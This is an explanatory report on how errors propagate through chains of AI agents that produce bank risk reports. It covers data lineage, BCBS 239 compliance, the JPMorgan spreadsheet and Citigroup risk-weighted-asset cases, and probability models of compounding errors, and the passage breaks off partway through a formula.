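# Error propagation and data lineage in multi-agent reporting pipelines

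## What is a multi-agent reporting pipeline, and what counts as an error in one?

A multi-agent reporting pipeline is a series of AI programs that turns an organisation's records into a report. One program gathers the data, others convert it and add it up, and the last writes the text that a board or a supervisor reads. Financial institutions already use language models for regulatory reporting, client letters and reconciliation, which means comparing two figures that should agree (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025, *LLM Output Drift*).

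In a chain like this, a mistake at an early stage can pass through every later stage and reach the reader looking like any other number. This is called error propagation. Data lineage is the record that lets someone trace a figure in the report back to the contract or ledger line behind it. Banks were struggling to keep such records long before AI agents arrived, under the Basel Committee's 2013 principles, known as BCBS 239.

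### Agents, stages and handoffs

In this report, an agent is a language model with a role, instructions and often tools, which acts on an input and produces an output. A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word. The tools are ordinary programs the model can call, such as a database query or a calculator.

Some writers define an agent more narrowly. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) at Australia's Gradient Institute reserve the word for systems that adapt their next step to what they find, and call a predefined sequence of model calls an "LLM workflow". A monthly bank report is probably the product of a workflow in this sense, since its stages hardly change from month to month. The distinction matters little here because workflows suffer similar cascades of error,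 as Reid and colleagues point out.

A reporting pipeline is a series of agents, often with ordinary code between them, in which each stage works on what earlier stages produced. A handoff is the point where one stage's output becomes another's input. Stages before a handoff are upstream of it, and stages after it are downstream. The output handed over can be a table, a file with named fields or a paragraph of prose, and the downstream agent may have nothing else to work from.

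*Better Deck or Different Judge?* (Gibert, Despujols and Rochet, 2026) describes one such pipeline, which drafts credit reviews, financing pitches and similar presentations for corporate and investment bankers. Ordinary code first turns the financial data into a registry of facts, each with its value, unit, period and type of origin. The registry lists information that only the bank holds as a named gap. A language model then states a recommendation, templates and further model calls supply the prose, and final checks reject numbers that the registry does not support. In an invented example, the registry lists a debt ratio as 2.99, and the checks reject a sentence that gives it as "about 3.0". The study's seventeen documents were exercises on public information, so they show how people build such a system but not how it performs on live credit decisions.

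*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), a study of errors in financial analysis, uses a simpler design of four agents in sequence, with no branches or loops. The next example has the same structure.

### A bank, a corporate group and four agents

Suppose a bank lends to three subsidiaries of one corporate group. Agent 1 extracts the loans from the contracts. Agent 2 converts foreign currencies into euros and matches each borrower to its parent group. Agent 3 adds up the group's loans and divides the total by the bank's Tier 1 capital of €1,000m. Tier 1 capital is the shareholders' equity and similar funds that absorb losses first. Agent 4 writes the paragraph for the risk report.

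| | Source record | Correct run | Agent 2 skips the conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subsidiary | €90m | €90m | €90m |
| Second subsidiary | £100m | €115m (at €1.15 to the pound) | €100m |
| Third subsidiary | €50m | €50m | €50m |
| Group total | | €255m | €240m |
| Share of Tier 1 capital | | 25.5% | 24.0% |

One of the two percentages is above the legal limit and the other is below it. The Basel Committee's *Large exposures* standard limits a bank's exposures to one borrower, or to a group of connected borrowers, to 25% of its Tier 1 capital at all times. The limit is 15% for lending between banks of global systemic importance. The three subsidiaries count as one borrower if the parent owns more than half of the votes in each. Exposures are measured at accounting value and include off-balance-sheet items such as undrawn credit lines. The example assumes there are no off-balance-sheet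 items.

At 25.5% the bank is €5m over the limit, and it must tell its supervisor immediately and bring the exposure down quickly. At 24.0% it is €10m under the limit and could lend the group more. The standard defines a large exposure as 10% of Tier 1 capital or above, so the group appears in the bank's return to the supervisor in both cases, but the return shows a breach only at 25.5%.

Agent 3 correctly added the numbers it received. Agent 4's statement that the bank is within its limit follows from agent 3's percentage. The only faulty step came two handoffs before the text.

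### Wrong without looking wrong

Conventional software can make the same mistake. If a programmer forgets the conversion, the program omits it for every sterling loan, every month, until somebody fixes the code. An agent may convert correctly in March but not in April, and when it makes a mistake, its output is usually still in the correct format.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models can fill in JSON, a text format with named fields that programs use to exchange data, with correct values. Nearly all the models produced valid JSON, but the best score for correct values was 83.0% when the source was text, 67.2% for images and 23.7% for audio. The gap between valid and correct output was even wider in one domain of *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extraction from PDF documents, where 90% of outputs were valid but 12.5% passed. Very long forms also led to invalid output.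 On a financial reporting form with 369 fields, none of the leading models in the test produced any valid output. Invalid output is better for a pipeline than valid output with wrong values, because the next program can reject a broken file.

Both tests date from the first months of 2026, and newer models probably extract data better. But *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, found the same pattern in October. On harder tasks, the workbooks stayed complete and structurally sound, but their calculations were more often wrong, and the most accurate agent solved only 59% of those tasks. One agent recorded a payroll-tax payment as money coming in. In another case, a loan model had 45 quarterly payments instead of 46, which left out the final coupon. Stronger agents made far fewer construction mistakes, but no fewer misreadings or errors of professional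 judgement.

A plausible wrong value is dangerous in a chain of agents because it gives the next agent no reason to question it. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K", and a purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units. They expect the receiving agent will usually accept such input uncritically, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

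The same input can lead to different outputs because language models normally draw each word at random from the likely candidates. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) ran one financial research agent seven times on the same 18 questions without changing anything. The agent met between 105 and 123 of the 149 marking criteria. For one company, it read the filing for the wrong fiscal period in six of the seven runs, and for three others it did so in some runs but not others.

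Results vary similarly for other agents and other kinds of work. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) had five models attempt each of 50 professional tasks five times. The share of tasks whose results changed between pass, partial credit and fail ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates also vary between rounds, and a separate one with Sonnet, on 87 tasks that included the same 50, gave 25%. Newer models are inconsistent too. On a second benchmark, of command-line tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on the first run, then failed 21 of them at least once in four repeats.

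Engineers can turn off much of the randomness. Khatchadourian and Franco set the randomness setting to zero and ran each financial task 16 times. Two small models gave identical output every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 12.5% of runs. They conclude that banks should prefer small models for regulated work, but five models are limited evidence for that. They also concede that repeatable output can still be wrong, as it would be in the bank example if an agent skipped the conversion every month.

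Agents can reach the same result through different steps each time they run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes outcome consistency, where repeated attempts all succeed or all fail, from trajectory consistency, where they follow similar steps, and warns that varying steps complicate compliance audits. An auditor who reruns the April report and gets 25.5% still does not know how the original run arrived at 24.0%.

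### The kinds of error

The skipped conversion is one of seven kinds of error that the example can show.

| Kind of error | In the example | Reported share of Tier 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Agent 1 reads the €50m loan as €5m | 21.0% |
| Omission | Agent 1 misses the third contract | 20.5% |
| Wrong match | Agent 2 lists the third subsidiary as an independent company | 20.5% |
| Wrong unit | Agent 2 treats £100m as €100m | 24.0% |
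| Wrong calculation | Agent 3 divides by total capital of, say, €1,250m instead of Tier 1 | 20.4% |
| Unsupported statement | Agent 4 adds that the exposure has fallen since last quarter, with no data for last quarter | 25.5% |
| Lost caveat | Agent 2 notes that its exchange rate is a month old, and agent 4 leaves the note out | 25.5% |

Omission and wrong match give the same percentage here, but only omission changes the bank's total lending. If agent 1 misses the contract, the total is €50m too low, and a comparison with the general ledger should reveal the discrepancy. If agent 2 fails to recognise the borrower, the total still matches the ledger exactly and only the grouping is wrong.

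An unsupported statement or a lost caveat can mislead even when every number is correct. At €1.10 to the pound, the group total would equal the €250m limit rather than exceed it. A reader who does not know that the rate is a month old cannot tell how certain the breach is.

*FinDeepIndicator* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building financial indicators from scratch, which meant choosing the formula, collecting the data, calculating and giving the answer. In 300 failed attempts, the first error was most often wrong data (50.1%), followed by missing fields (19.8%), the wrong period (10.2%), a wrong formula (8.6%), unit conversion (7.6%) and calculation (2.7%). The best system got about 40% of final answers right. When agents were given the formula and the raw data, accuracy on company and macroeconomic indicators generally rose above 80%.

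Those shares will be different at a bank. The agents tested had to find their data on the open web, whereas agent 1 reads the bank's own contracts, so retrieval errors should be rarer at the bank. The scoring also covered only formulas and numbers, so it missed unsupported statements and lost caveats in the prose.

Error counts from different studies are hard to compare because researchers categorize errors differently. Yang and colleagues count unit conversion errors as data errors. *BuySideFlow* (2026), a benchmark for investment research agents, has a computation category that includes currency conversion, scaling and premature rounding, and a separate category for mistaken identity keys. Agent 2's slip would therefore be a data error in the first study and a computation error in the second. Galeone and colleagues classify errors by who would have to fix them. In one run, their agent opened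 the 2024 annual filing although the 2025 one was in the same search results. They attributed this error to the agent's instructions, which should have told it to check the period.

### Size and materiality

An error is material if its size or position would change a reader's decision. The skipped conversion takes €15m, about 6%, off the group total. If the first subsidiary had borrowed €30m instead of €90m, the same error would have turned 19.5% into 18.0%, and nobody watching the limit would have acted differently. A much smaller error can matter more. If agent 1 had understated one loan by €6m and agent 2 had converted correctly, the total would have been €249m, or 24.9%, which would have hidden the breach.

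A fixed percentage tolerance misses that second case. Khatchadourian and Franco accept differences of up to 5% when they check totals, a threshold they link to materiality practice in auditing. The €6m error is 2.4% of the true total, so it would pass. The error matters in this example because the total is close to a limit, which a percentage tolerance doesn't take into account.

Benchmarks can also count immaterial errors as failures. For example, Galeone and colleagues recorded a failure when an agent rounded 60.41 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to 60, which few readers would mind. An agent's error rate on a benchmark could therefore be well above or below its rate of material errors.

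### Lineage and provenance

Lineage here means the record of which sources and transformations a figure or statement depends on. For the 25.5%, it consists of three loan contracts, an exchange rate, the match of three borrowers to one parent, an addition, and a division by a capital figure that has its own lineage. The loan contracts are source records, the original entries from which the reported figure is derived. Provenance includes the lineage and also records who produced the data and on what authority, such as which desk booked the sterling loan, who set the rate of 1.15, and who approved the capital figure.

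Other writers distinguish provenance from lineage differently. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of research on the data behind language models, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to treat the terms as synonyms. They use provenance for where data came from and lineage for how it changed over its life, so neither contains the other. Yet the definition of provenance they quote at the start of the same passage covers both "origins and processing", which suggests that usage is unsettled.

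*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) also extends lineage forwards. Its "decision–action lineage" runs from source data through the decision to the action and its effects, with one entry for each handoff between agents. Under that definition, the record would also include the bank's next loan to the group. The narrower sense, which stops at the report, is enough to trace a figure back to its source, and formal models of lineage can make it more exact.

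In the faulty run, a complete lineage record for the 24.0% would list three contracts, the match to the parent, an addition and a division, but no exchange rate. Nothing in Agent 4's paragraph indicates that the exchange rate is missing.

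## Why do banks struggle to trace the figures in their risk reports?

The financial crisis that began in 2007 showed that many banks, including some of the world's largest, could not add up how much they had at stake with one borrower or in one sector. The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), or BCBS 239, ranks this among the most significant lessons of the crisis.

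The sum is easy in the example of the bank and the three subsidiaries because one agent holds all three contracts. A real bank may have made the first loan from its head office, the sterling loan from a London subsidiary and the third through a leasing company it bought years ago. Each business may have its own system and customer numbers. To reach €255m, somebody has to know that all three loans exist, see that the borrowers share a parent, and convert the pounds to euros. If that takes three weeks in a crisis, the group may fail before the bank knows how much it lent to it.

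### What BCBS 239 requires

The standard has 14 principles, 11 for banks and 3 for supervisors. Principles 1 and 2 cover governance and infrastructure, 3 to 6 cover how banks gather and add up risk data, and 7 to 11 cover the reports. Under the last three, supervisors should review banks' compliance, make them fix any problems, and cooperate with supervisors in other countries.

The standard applies first to global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the whole financial system. Banks that the Financial Stability Board put in this class in 2011 or 2012 had until January 2016 to comply. Banks added later had three years. The Committee also urged national supervisors to apply the principles to banks that matter mainly in their own country.

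Principles 2 to 6 largely determine whether a bank can produce a figure like the 25.5%. The table gives one requirement from each.

| Principle | One requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Data architecture and IT infrastructure | Single identifiers or shared naming rules for customers across the group | All three systems use the same code for the corporate group |
| 3. Accuracy and integrity | Comparison of risk data with its sources, including the accounts where appropriate | The bank compares its loans with the general ledger and notices a missing contract |
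| 4. Completeness | Coverage of all material exposures, on and off the balance sheet | An undrawn credit line to a subsidiary, if there were one, would count |
| 5. Timeliness | Rapid totals in a crisis for critical risks, such as the exposure to a large corporate borrower | The bank can produce the 25.5% at once if the group gets into difficulty |
| 6. Adaptability | Totals on request, such as credit exposure to a list of countries on a given date | The bank can total its loans to British borrowers on 31 March |

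Some of these requirements are flexible. A bank may keep several data models if it has robust automated procedures for reconciling them. It may also use spreadsheets if it has effective controls over them. The Committee still wants aggregation to be "largely automated" and controls over risk data to be as strong as those over accounting data. Principle 5 sets no deadline in hours or days, because the right speed depends on the risk and on the bank.

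Under the Committee's definition of materiality, a bank may leave information out only if the omission would not change what the board or senior managers decide. The bank must consider more than the size of the missing exposure. By that test, the €6m understatement that hid the breach in the bank example is material.

The 2013 text does not use the word "lineage", but its requirements create a need for it. Banks must document and explain every aggregation process, automated or manual. The Committee also defines reconciliation to include explaining any differences. If a bank's risk report shows €240m and its ledger shows €255m, the bank cannot explain the €15m difference without knowing how it produced each figure.

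### Two banks out of 31

Supervisors rated 31 of the largest banks on data from June 2022, more than six years after the first deadline. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) reports that only two banks complied fully with every principle, and that no principle was fully met by all 31. The previous report, from April 2020, found no fully compliant bank.

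The count of two fully compliant banks makes the record look worse than the individual ratings do. Supervisors rate each principle from 1 (not adopted) to 4 (fully complied with). A 2 means that the bank still needs significant actions, and a 3 means that only minor ones remain. A single 3 keeps a bank from being fully compliant, even if it scores 4 on every other principle. Most banks had a 3 or a 4 across the principles.

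Average ratings were higher in 2022 than in 2017, but the changes since 2019 were mixed. The Committee describes how the ratings changed for seven of the principles.

| Principle | Change from 2019 to 2022 |
|---|---|
| 1. Governance | More banks fully compliant, but a slightly lower average, and one bank fell to the lowest rating |
| 2. Data architecture and IT infrastructure | More banks fully compliant |
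| 4. Completeness | Average roughly unchanged |
| 5. Timeliness | Lower average and fewer banks fully compliant |
| 6. Adaptability | Average roughly unchanged, but fewer banks fully compliant |
| 7. Accuracy of reports | Lower average and fewer banks fully compliant |
| 9. Clarity of reports | Average roughly unchanged |

The Committee suggests that banks' ratings may have fallen because some supervisors had begun to inspect more closely and the pandemic had revealed weaknesses nobody had noticed before. The lower ratings therefore don't necessarily mean that banks became slower and less accurate.

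Banks also tended to rate themselves higher than their supervisors rated them. Some had declared themselves fully compliant several assessments earlier while still running multi-year programmes to repair widespread data problems. Most of these banks read the principles narrowly, as not covering those problems.

A rating of 4 means that a bank achieves the objective of the principle with its existing systems and processes, but none of the ratings measures how many figures in a bank's reports are wrong. Errors are still possible at a 4, and a bank with a 2 can publish correct figures if enough people check them by hand each month. The 2022 result therefore shows that supervisors saw gaps in how 29 of 31 banks produce and check their reports, not that those banks were sending out wrong ones.

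There is some direct evidence of wrong figures in risk reports, but it doesn't show how common they are. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, reviewed 25 of them in a programme launched in 2016 and found that none fully followed BCBS 239. The ECB's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024) reports "large-scale miscalculations" of important risk ratios and limits, which the ECB traced to reconciliation errors, extensive manual adjustments, inconsistent or incomplete data and weak controls. Many monthly risk reports took 40 working days or more to produce, by which time the next month's report was already due.

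The 2022 count of compliant banks is still the latest. The Basel Committee's January newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), draws on recent meetings with supervisors and banks but contains no ratings. The Committee reports progress but still calls lineage a challenging part of the standard. It also says that producing ad hoc reports in a crisis is a significant hurdle for some banks. For the euro area, the ECB wrote in 2024 that progress had been generally insufficient. In its annual review for 2023, risk data aggregation and reporting was the worst-rated area of banks' internal governance. The ECB's supervisory priorities for 2026 to 2028 also include weak risk reporting.

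### How much lineage the ECB expects

The ECB is much more explicit about lineage than the Basel Committee was in 2013. It expects complete and up-to-date lineage from the point where data enters the bank, through each extraction and transformation, to the report. The requirement covers a bank's risk indicators and their "critical data elements", the inputs that directly or significantly affect an indicator's value. Each bank chooses its indicators, but it must include those it uses to set its risk appetite and the other key indicators in its internal, financial and supervisory reports.

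If the share of Tier 1 capital lent to one group is such an indicator, its critical data elements would include the loan amounts, their currencies, the exchange rate, the link between each borrower and its parent company, and Tier 1 capital. The bank would not have to trace the lending officer's telephone number, even though it is in the same database.

The ECB also wants lineage at the level of data attributes, which usually means columns in a table. Many banks had hoped to document only the flow between systems. In the example, a system-level diagram would show arrows from the loan system to the currency converter and from the converter to the risk database. An attribute-level record would show that the column for exposure in euros depends on the columns for loan amount, currency and exchange rate. *What is Data Lineage?*, a page by Solidatus, which sells lineage software, quotes the ECB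 as telling banks that system-level lineage does not meet its expectations.

The difference between attribute-level and system-level lineage affects how quickly a bank can find an error. According to the ECB, the purposes of lineage include helping a bank trace a problem to its source in good time, check that controls sit at the right points in the flow, and find the data for an unusual request. Someone who suspects the 24.0% is wrong could use the attribute-level record to find the exchange-rate column and check its three values. The system-level diagram would only show them which teams to call.

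Even attribute-level lineage describes columns rather than individual values. It shows that the euro exposure should depend on an exchange rate, but not that somebody typed over the result for one loan in April.

### Following one loan through the bank

The difficulties listed by the Basel Committee and the ECB are easier to understand in the order they affect a loan, such as the sterling loan of £100m.

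Large banks still run many old systems side by side, and the Basel Committee gives fragmented systems, old technology and manual processes as the main reasons for slow progress in improving risk data. Several banks also lack a common taxonomy, an agreed set of names and definitions for their data. For the same loan, "exposure" may mean the amount drawn in the London system and the full credit limit at head office. Adding figures from the two systems gives a total that matches neither definition, and a reader could not tell why from a list of sources.

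A merger adds more systems. Suppose the bank bought the London lender five years ago. The acquired system still lists the borrower under a former name, and the staff who knew what the system's codes meant may have left. The Basel Committee expects a bank to examine the target's risk data before a material acquisition and set a timetable for integrating it. Until the integration is complete, the bank needs a table that translates one set of customer codes into the other, and any row could match two different customers.

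The bank next copies the loan into a central store. One bank in the Committee's case studies had many "data lakes", which hold data in its original form. The lakes were spread across the group and managed in different ways, and some of the data was unused or duplicated. If two copies of the sterling loan have different balances because one is a week older, anyone tracing the figure has to find out which copy the report used. The case-study bank reduced the duplication by listing every lake and asking what business purpose each served, though local rules, small budgets and a lack of expert staff slowed the work in some countries.

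Bank staff also adjust data by hand. For example, an analyst sees that a balance is missing on the last day of the month, looks it up and types it into a spreadsheet. This may well make the report more accurate, but an automated lineage tool that traces the figure backwards will stop at the typed number because the cell has no formula. Somebody then has to ask the analyst where the number came from. The ECB therefore expects banks to document manual steps, have a second person check them, keep a trail of changes and maintain an inventory of the tools that staff build for themselves.

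The lineage record also goes out of date, because part of the lineage changes each time the bank replaces a system, renames a column or launches a product. The bank therefore has to keep updating the record after it is first completed. It also needs to keep old versions, since a supervisor may ask in June about a figure from January. The Basel Committee lists this constant change among the main obstacles, together with the labour of keeping lineage current and the difficulty of finding suitable software.

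A foreign subsidiary may also send head office a total instead of individual loans, sometimes because the law restricts what it can share. The London subsidiary might report £2bn of corporate loans in one line. Head office can add that line to the group's total lending, but it cannot pick out the £100m that belongs with the other two loans. Some banks now collect individual transactions from local systems. This lets them regroup the data and trace it further back, but they have to handle far more of it.

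All these weaknesses get worse under stress, when supervisors ask for numbers that the bank does not normally produce. According to the Basel Committee, some banks met such requests during the pandemic by returning to manual work that they could not have sustained for long. Another bank mostly held group-level totals and realised only during recent crises that it needed to know its exposure to individual counterparties. Manual work under time pressure adds steps that no existing lineage record covers, at a time when the board is relying on the result.

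### JPMorgan's spreadsheet formula

JPMorgan's 2012 loss shows what can happen at a manual step. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested surplus deposits, had built a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers default. The position lost at least $6.2bn that year.

The office measured its risk with a value-at-risk model, which estimates a loss that the portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. In January 2012 it introduced a new model. The calculated risk fell by half overnight, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, an investment site's summary of the Senate subcommittee's investigation. The summary quotes the subcommittee as saying that the model's developer also operated it and that someone had to upload trading data by hand every day.

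JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that the model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and that staff copied and pasted data from one to the next. It also found that, to measure how much a rate had moved, one formula subtracted the old rate from the new one and then divided by the sum of the two. The developer had meant to divide by their average.

If a rate goes from 100 to 110, the average is 105 and the correct relative change is 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the formula halved every change it processed. Volatility measures the typical size of these changes, so it would also come out at half its true value, and value-at-risk rises and falls with volatility.

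The task force thought the error had probably lowered value-at-risk, but it could not determine by how much, partly because it was unclear whether the error affected every instrument. It was also unclear when the error had entered the calculation. The task force did not attribute the overnight fall of 50% to the halving, although the two figures match. The error made the position look safer while the traders were still adding to it, but it did not cause the trading loss.

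A list of sources would not have revealed this mistake, because the calculation used the correct old and new rates and only the formula was wrong. Lineage therefore has to include transformations as well as inputs. The bank would also have needed dated versions of the spreadsheet to find out when the error began.

### How often people get spreadsheets wrong

*What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors*, by Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii, last revised in 2008, collects studies in which researchers audited spreadsheets cell by cell. Of 113 spreadsheets that organisations were using, 88% contained errors. Panko concluded that even carefully built spreadsheets have mistakes in at least 1% of their formula cells.

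Stephen Powell, Kenneth Baker and Barry Lawson of Dartmouth College found similar error rates in 50 spreadsheets from working organisations. Between 0.8% and 1.8% of formula cells were wrong, depending on what they counted as an error. At those rates, a risk spreadsheet with 2,000 formulas would contain 16 to 36 faulty ones. In a second study, of 25 spreadsheets, they calculated the errors' effect on the results. Many errors changed no numbers and others affected only unimportant parts of the workbook, but a few changed key results substantially.

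These error rates are the best available baseline for human work in a reporting pipeline, but they fit banks imperfectly. The audits covered many kinds of organisation, and a risk department with second reviewers and formal controls may make fewer errors. However, auditors probably miss some errors, so the true rates could be higher.

The audit rates also measure errors per cell, while most tests of AI agents score whole tasks, and one wrong cell can be enough to fail a task. The best agent's score of 59% on the harder tasks of *MBABench-2.0* therefore can't be compared directly with a person's 1% error rate per cell. A fair comparison would need people and agents to build the same workbooks.

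### Citigroup's orders and the $35bn error

Citigroup's case shows how long repairs can take, even under direct pressure from regulators. In 2020 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, ordered Citigroup to fix its risk management and controls, and the bank paid a $400m fine. Butcher (2026) recounts in *This could be good news for Citi people* that the OCC found Citigroup had failed to maintain a data governance programme that matched its size, complexity and risks. The bank hired thousands of people to fix the problems.

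In July 2024 the regulators fined Citigroup a further $136m over data quality and risk controls and added to the 2020 requirements. They lifted those additions in December 2025, but the original orders remain in force. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* reported, citing Reuters, that Citigroup hoped to give regulators an internal audit by the first quarter of 2027 to persuade them to end the orders.

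In November a new error came to light, an understatement of about $35bn in the risk-weighted assets of Citigroup's British securities unit. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets multiplied by factors that reflect their riskiness, and they determine how much capital the bank needs. According to International Business Times' *Citi Forced To Inject Capital After Underestimating Risky Assets By $35 Billion* (2026), which draws partly on Reuters, the unit had calculated the risk of some trades with an internal model that regulators had not authorised for them, and the standard model gave a much higher figure.

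The Chinese news service 财联社 reports in *花旗发生350亿美元记账失误* (2026) that an employee noticed the shortfall in the summer and that Citigroup put about $3bn into the unit. The amount is plausible, since the basic international capital minimum of 8% would require $2.8bn for $35bn of risk-weighted assets. Citigroup says that the unit met its regulatory minimums throughout and that the error did not affect the parent company or the main bank.

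A comparison with the ledger might not have caught this error, because the assets could match the accounts exactly and still have the wrong risk weights. Lineage could show which model produced the figure, but a checker would also need to know which trades the regulator had approved that model for to see that it was the wrong one. That approval information is part of the figure's provenance.

How serious the error was depends on what it is compared with. It came to about 2.7% of the whole group's risk-weighted assets, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网财经's *350亿美元风险被漏算，华尔街巨头再翻车* (2026), and was a problem mainly for one subsidiary. Reuters could not confirm whether the group totals that Citigroup published for June and September already included the correction. Wells Fargo bank analyst Mike Mayo and colleagues thought the error was insignificant in regulatory terms and argued that banks should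 not be held to a standard of zero mistakes. That seems reasonable, but neither BCBS 239 nor the ECB's guide gives an acceptable error rate.

### Cost and vagueness

Making these figures traceable is expensive, and banks have to pay for the work years before they see any benefit. The Basel Committee acknowledged this in 2013 and warned that banks might give the work less priority as memories of the financial crisis faded. It argued that the long-term benefits would outweigh the investment, but estimated neither. Ten years later, it found that many banks' programmes had been underfunded and too narrow, and had received too little attention from their boards.

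The ECB gives more reasons, including lower operating costs, fewer losses and better decisions. The two industry studies it cites for the economic benefits are weak support because they come from McKinsey and Deloitte, consultancies that advise banks on this kind of work. The ECB also concedes that hardly anyone systematically records losses from poor data, which it believes leads banks to underestimate the benefits. The lack of records also means that outsiders cannot check whether the benefits exceed the cost.

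The charge of vagueness is partly fair, because banks have to guess what their supervisors will accept as "appropriate", "timely" or "largely automated". The gap between banks' ratings of themselves and their supervisors' ratings suggests that many guessed wrong. The ECB's *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation* (2024) records that more than 300 people attended a meeting in September 2023 where the ECB discussed concerns and uncertainties about its draft guide.

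Supervisors reply that some of the vagueness is deliberate. Banks differ in size and business, and the Basel Committee says it is not looking for them all to converge on one approach. The ECB became more specific where it thought banks had used this freedom to do too little. Besides setting rules on lineage, it now considers a monthly or quarterly risk report too slow if it takes more than 20 working days in normal times. But it still asks each bank's management to define what adherence to BCBS 239 means for that bank, so some uncertainty remains.

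Weak enforcement probably also contributed to the delay. Some countries never made BCBS 239 a legal requirement. When supervisors found shortcomings, they mostly sent letters or ordered independent reviews, and very rarely raised capital requirements or restricted a bank's business. A bank that expects only another letter can rationally put off an expensive project. The ECB has since threatened sanctions, higher capital requirements and, in severe cases, the removal of responsible managers.

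Some banks hope that AI will make lineage cheaper by discovering data flows and keeping the documentation up to date. The Basel Committee said in 2023 and again in January 2026 that such tools depend on good source data, which many banks still lack. If two systems list the third subsidiary under different names and neither records its parent, the group total will still be €50m too low even if a tool documents both entries perfectly.

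## How fast do errors build up along a chain?

Suppose each of the four agents in the bank example does its step correctly 95% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated and nobody corrects them, all four steps are right in 81% of reports (0.95^4). With 20 such agents, every step is right in only 36% of reports. In general, the chance that all n steps are right is p^n, where p is the chance that a single step is right.

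Engineers know this rule as Lusser's law and used it for machines long before anyone chained language models. The technology publisher O'Reilly applies it to a chain of ten agents, each 98% reliable, and gets an 81.7% chance that the whole chain succeeds. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule to calculate how many stages a chain can have before its chance of success falls to a chosen level s. The number is ln s ÷ ln p, where p is the accuracy of each stage. The chance of success drops to one half at about 14 stages if each is 95% accurate, 69 stages at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore allows a chain ten times as long, even though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps.

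The formula assumes that every stage is equally likely to be right, that an error at one stage doesn't change the chance of an error at another, and that no stage corrects an earlier error.

When stages differ in accuracy, multiplying their accuracies still gives the accuracy of the chain. If the bank's agents are right 90%, 95%, 99.9% and 98% of the time, the chain is right 84% of the time, which is worse than its weakest agent. It is harder to allow for an agent whose accuracy changes during a run. Sinha and colleagues tested for such changes with a very simple task. They gave each model a list of common words with a number beside each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual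 turns fell as the task went on. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, and the more they planted, the further it fell.

The effect of planted errors disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering, even when every earlier total was wrong. Most leading models now reason this way, so the effect is probably a smaller problem than it was in 2025. It also matters less between agents than within one. In the bank example, agent 3 receives agent 2's table but not the history of agent 2's mistakes.

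### Adding repair

Agents can also correct what earlier agents got wrong, or spoil work that reached them correct. The repair rate r is the chance that a stage corrects an error it receives, and the harm rate e is the chance that it spoils something correct. If x(k) is the chance that the work is wrong after stage k, the chance after the next stage is

x(k+1) = x(k)(1 − r) + (1 − x(k))e

The first term covers work that was already wrong and that the stage failed to fix, and the second covers correct work that the stage made wrong.

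If the source records are correct and each stage spoils 5% of the correct work it receives (the harm rate, e) and repairs 30% of the wrong work (the repair rate, r), then 5% of the work is wrong after one stage. After two stages, the error rate is 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.25%. After four, it is 11.7%, compared with 18.5% without repair. The increases get smaller because each stage receives more errors to repair and less correct work to spoil. Repairs and new errors balance when the error rate is e/(e + r), which is 14.3% in this example.

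The next table keeps the harm rate at 5% and lowers the repair rate to zero.

| Repair rate | Wrong after 4 stages | Wrong after 20 stages | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11.7% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 15.9% | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| 1% | 18.3% | 59.2% | 83.3% |
| 0% | 18.5% | 64.2% | 100% |

As the repair rate approaches zero, the eventual level approaches 100% and the model becomes the common formula. But a chain with little repair takes many stages to reach its eventual level. With four stages, a repair rate of 1% gives almost the same result as no repair, so the short pipelines that banks are likely to build first will not show whether their agents can repair a small share of errors.

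Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equation for models that reconsider their own answers. They measured the two rates in one round of correction and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions fitted well for eight models on eight sets of questions, and the level that accuracy approached did not depend on how accurate the first answers were. But the models were older ones such as GPT-4 Turbo, and each round repeated the same question. The bank's agents have different jobs, so the rates will differ from stage to stage. Agent 2 might well notice that a sterling loan hasn't been converted, but agent 4 has little chance of noticing because it sees only percentages.

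A checking step has its own repair and harm rates. O'Reilly's example adds a check that catches 90% of errors, which raises each 98% agent to 99.8% and the chain of ten to 98.0%. This assumes that the check repairs everything it catches and never damages correct work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a fuller formula for the accuracy of a checked step:

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

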